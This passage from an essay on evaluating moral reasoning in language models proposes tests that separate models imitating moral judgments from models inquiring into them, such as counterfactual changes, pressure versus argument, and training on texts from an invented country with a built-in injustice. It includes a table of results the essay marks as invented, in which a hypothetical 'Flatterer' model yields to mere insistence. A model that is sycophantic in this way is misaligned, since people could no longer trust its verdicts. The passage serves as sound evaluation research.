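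In some of the pairs, the researchers would change something that matters to the case in one trial, such as how much pain a patient is in, and something that does not in the other, such as the order of the names. The score should be the percentage of relevant changes that alter the model's verdict minus the percentage of irrelevant changes that do. A model that changes its verdict after 90 per cent of relevant changes and 5 per cent of irrelevant ones would then score 85. A model that always or never changes its verdict would score 0, even though it responds correctly to every change of one kind.

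Deciding which changes are relevant takes moral judgment. The researchers could rely less on their own judgment by first asking the model which facts ought to matter and then checking whether it follows its own answer. They should also alter the facts the model gives as its reasons. If the auditor says that a patient should wait because she arrived late, and it gives the same verdict when she arrives early, her lateness probably wasn't its reason. None of the 69 papers in the survey included this check.

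A good imitator could pass these trials because it would have learned which facts people respond to. Even the hospital's ranking machine responds to pain. But the trials would expose models that respond to labels and word order.

Other tests would compare how argument and pressure affect a model's verdict. After the model gives its verdict, a doctor disagrees. In one version he only insists and mentions his thirty years on the ward. In another he gives a good argument, and in a third he gives a bad argument of the same length and in the same confident tone. The good argument should sway an inquirer much more than the bad argument or the insistence. The researchers would need new arguments, because the model's training data may include familiar ones along with people's opinions of them. They could base the bad argument on a misreading of the patients' records, so that anyone who checked the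 records would see the error.

The most important tests would involve moral mistakes that run through everything a model has learned, because a model that imitates moral judgments and one that inquires into moral truth would differ most on those. Researchers may share these mistakes and so fail to notice them, but they could avoid this problem by deliberately training a model on a mistake they already recognize.

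Suppose researchers create the records, textbooks and letters of an imaginary country whose hospitals treat one group's pain as half as important as everyone else's. The texts contain no criticism of this practice, but they do contain ideas that conflict with it, such as the idea that pain matters because of how it feels to the person who has it. The researchers train a model on these texts alone, give it a hospital's records, and ask for a report on how the wards are running, without mentioning fairness. An imitator would describe the practice as normal or leave it out, while an inquirer might ask what justifies it.

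The test would also need a second imaginary country, where the same group gets lower priority for a good reason. For example, its members' pain might respond to tablets they can take at home, so they would gain less from a bed. A model that objects to the lower priority in both countries has learned only to object to unequal numbers.

The table gives invented results for four models. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of trials in which the model should respond and does, and the second is the percentage in which it should not respond but does.

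| Model | Changes its verdict: relevant / irrelevant change | Gives way: good argument / mere pressure | Objects: unjustified / justified inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 90 / 5 | 25 / 15 | 5 / 5 |
| Flatterer | 80 / 30 | 85 / 80 | 5 / 5 |
| Fault-finder | 85 / 10 | 30 / 20 | 95 / 90 |
| Inquirer | 90 / 5 | 75 / 10 | 60 / 10 |

The imitator and the inquirer look identical in the first column and differ greatly in the other two. The fault-finder finds more of the real injustices than the inquirer does, but it objects almost as often when there is no injustice.

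Real texts from the past would be easier to use than imaginary ones, as with Brophy's model trained on writing from before the American Civil War. But some people in that period wrote against slavery, so a model that condemned it might be imitating them. An invented country lets the researchers control what dissent the model has read, but a model needs an enormous amount of text to learn to reason well. If a small model failed to object, we could not tell whether it was unable to question its values or unable to reason about much at all.

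How much a success would prove depends on what the texts contain. If they state a principle that conflicts with the discount, a model could find the fault by noticing the inconsistency. Street's constructivism describes this kind of inquiry, and people often correct themselves this way. The researchers could then remove the conflicting principles a few at a time. If the model stopped objecting once they were all gone, it would resemble JoJo, who can find nothing in his values that counts against his cruelty. If it kept objecting because of how the patients described their pain, realists should find that result much more interesting.

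Researchers can only plant mistakes that they already recognise. To look for mistakes that they share with the model's training text, they could return to the 80 questions on which the inquirer and the raters disagreed. They could show new readers the model's best case for each answer, without revealing which answer the model had given. If the readers sided with the model on most of the questions, the researchers would have some reason to think it had found real mistakes. This would not settle who was right, because readers can be persuaded by a bad argument or reject a good one out of prejudice. But it would direct the researchers to the cases where a shared mistake is most likely, which an agreement score counts as the model's errors.
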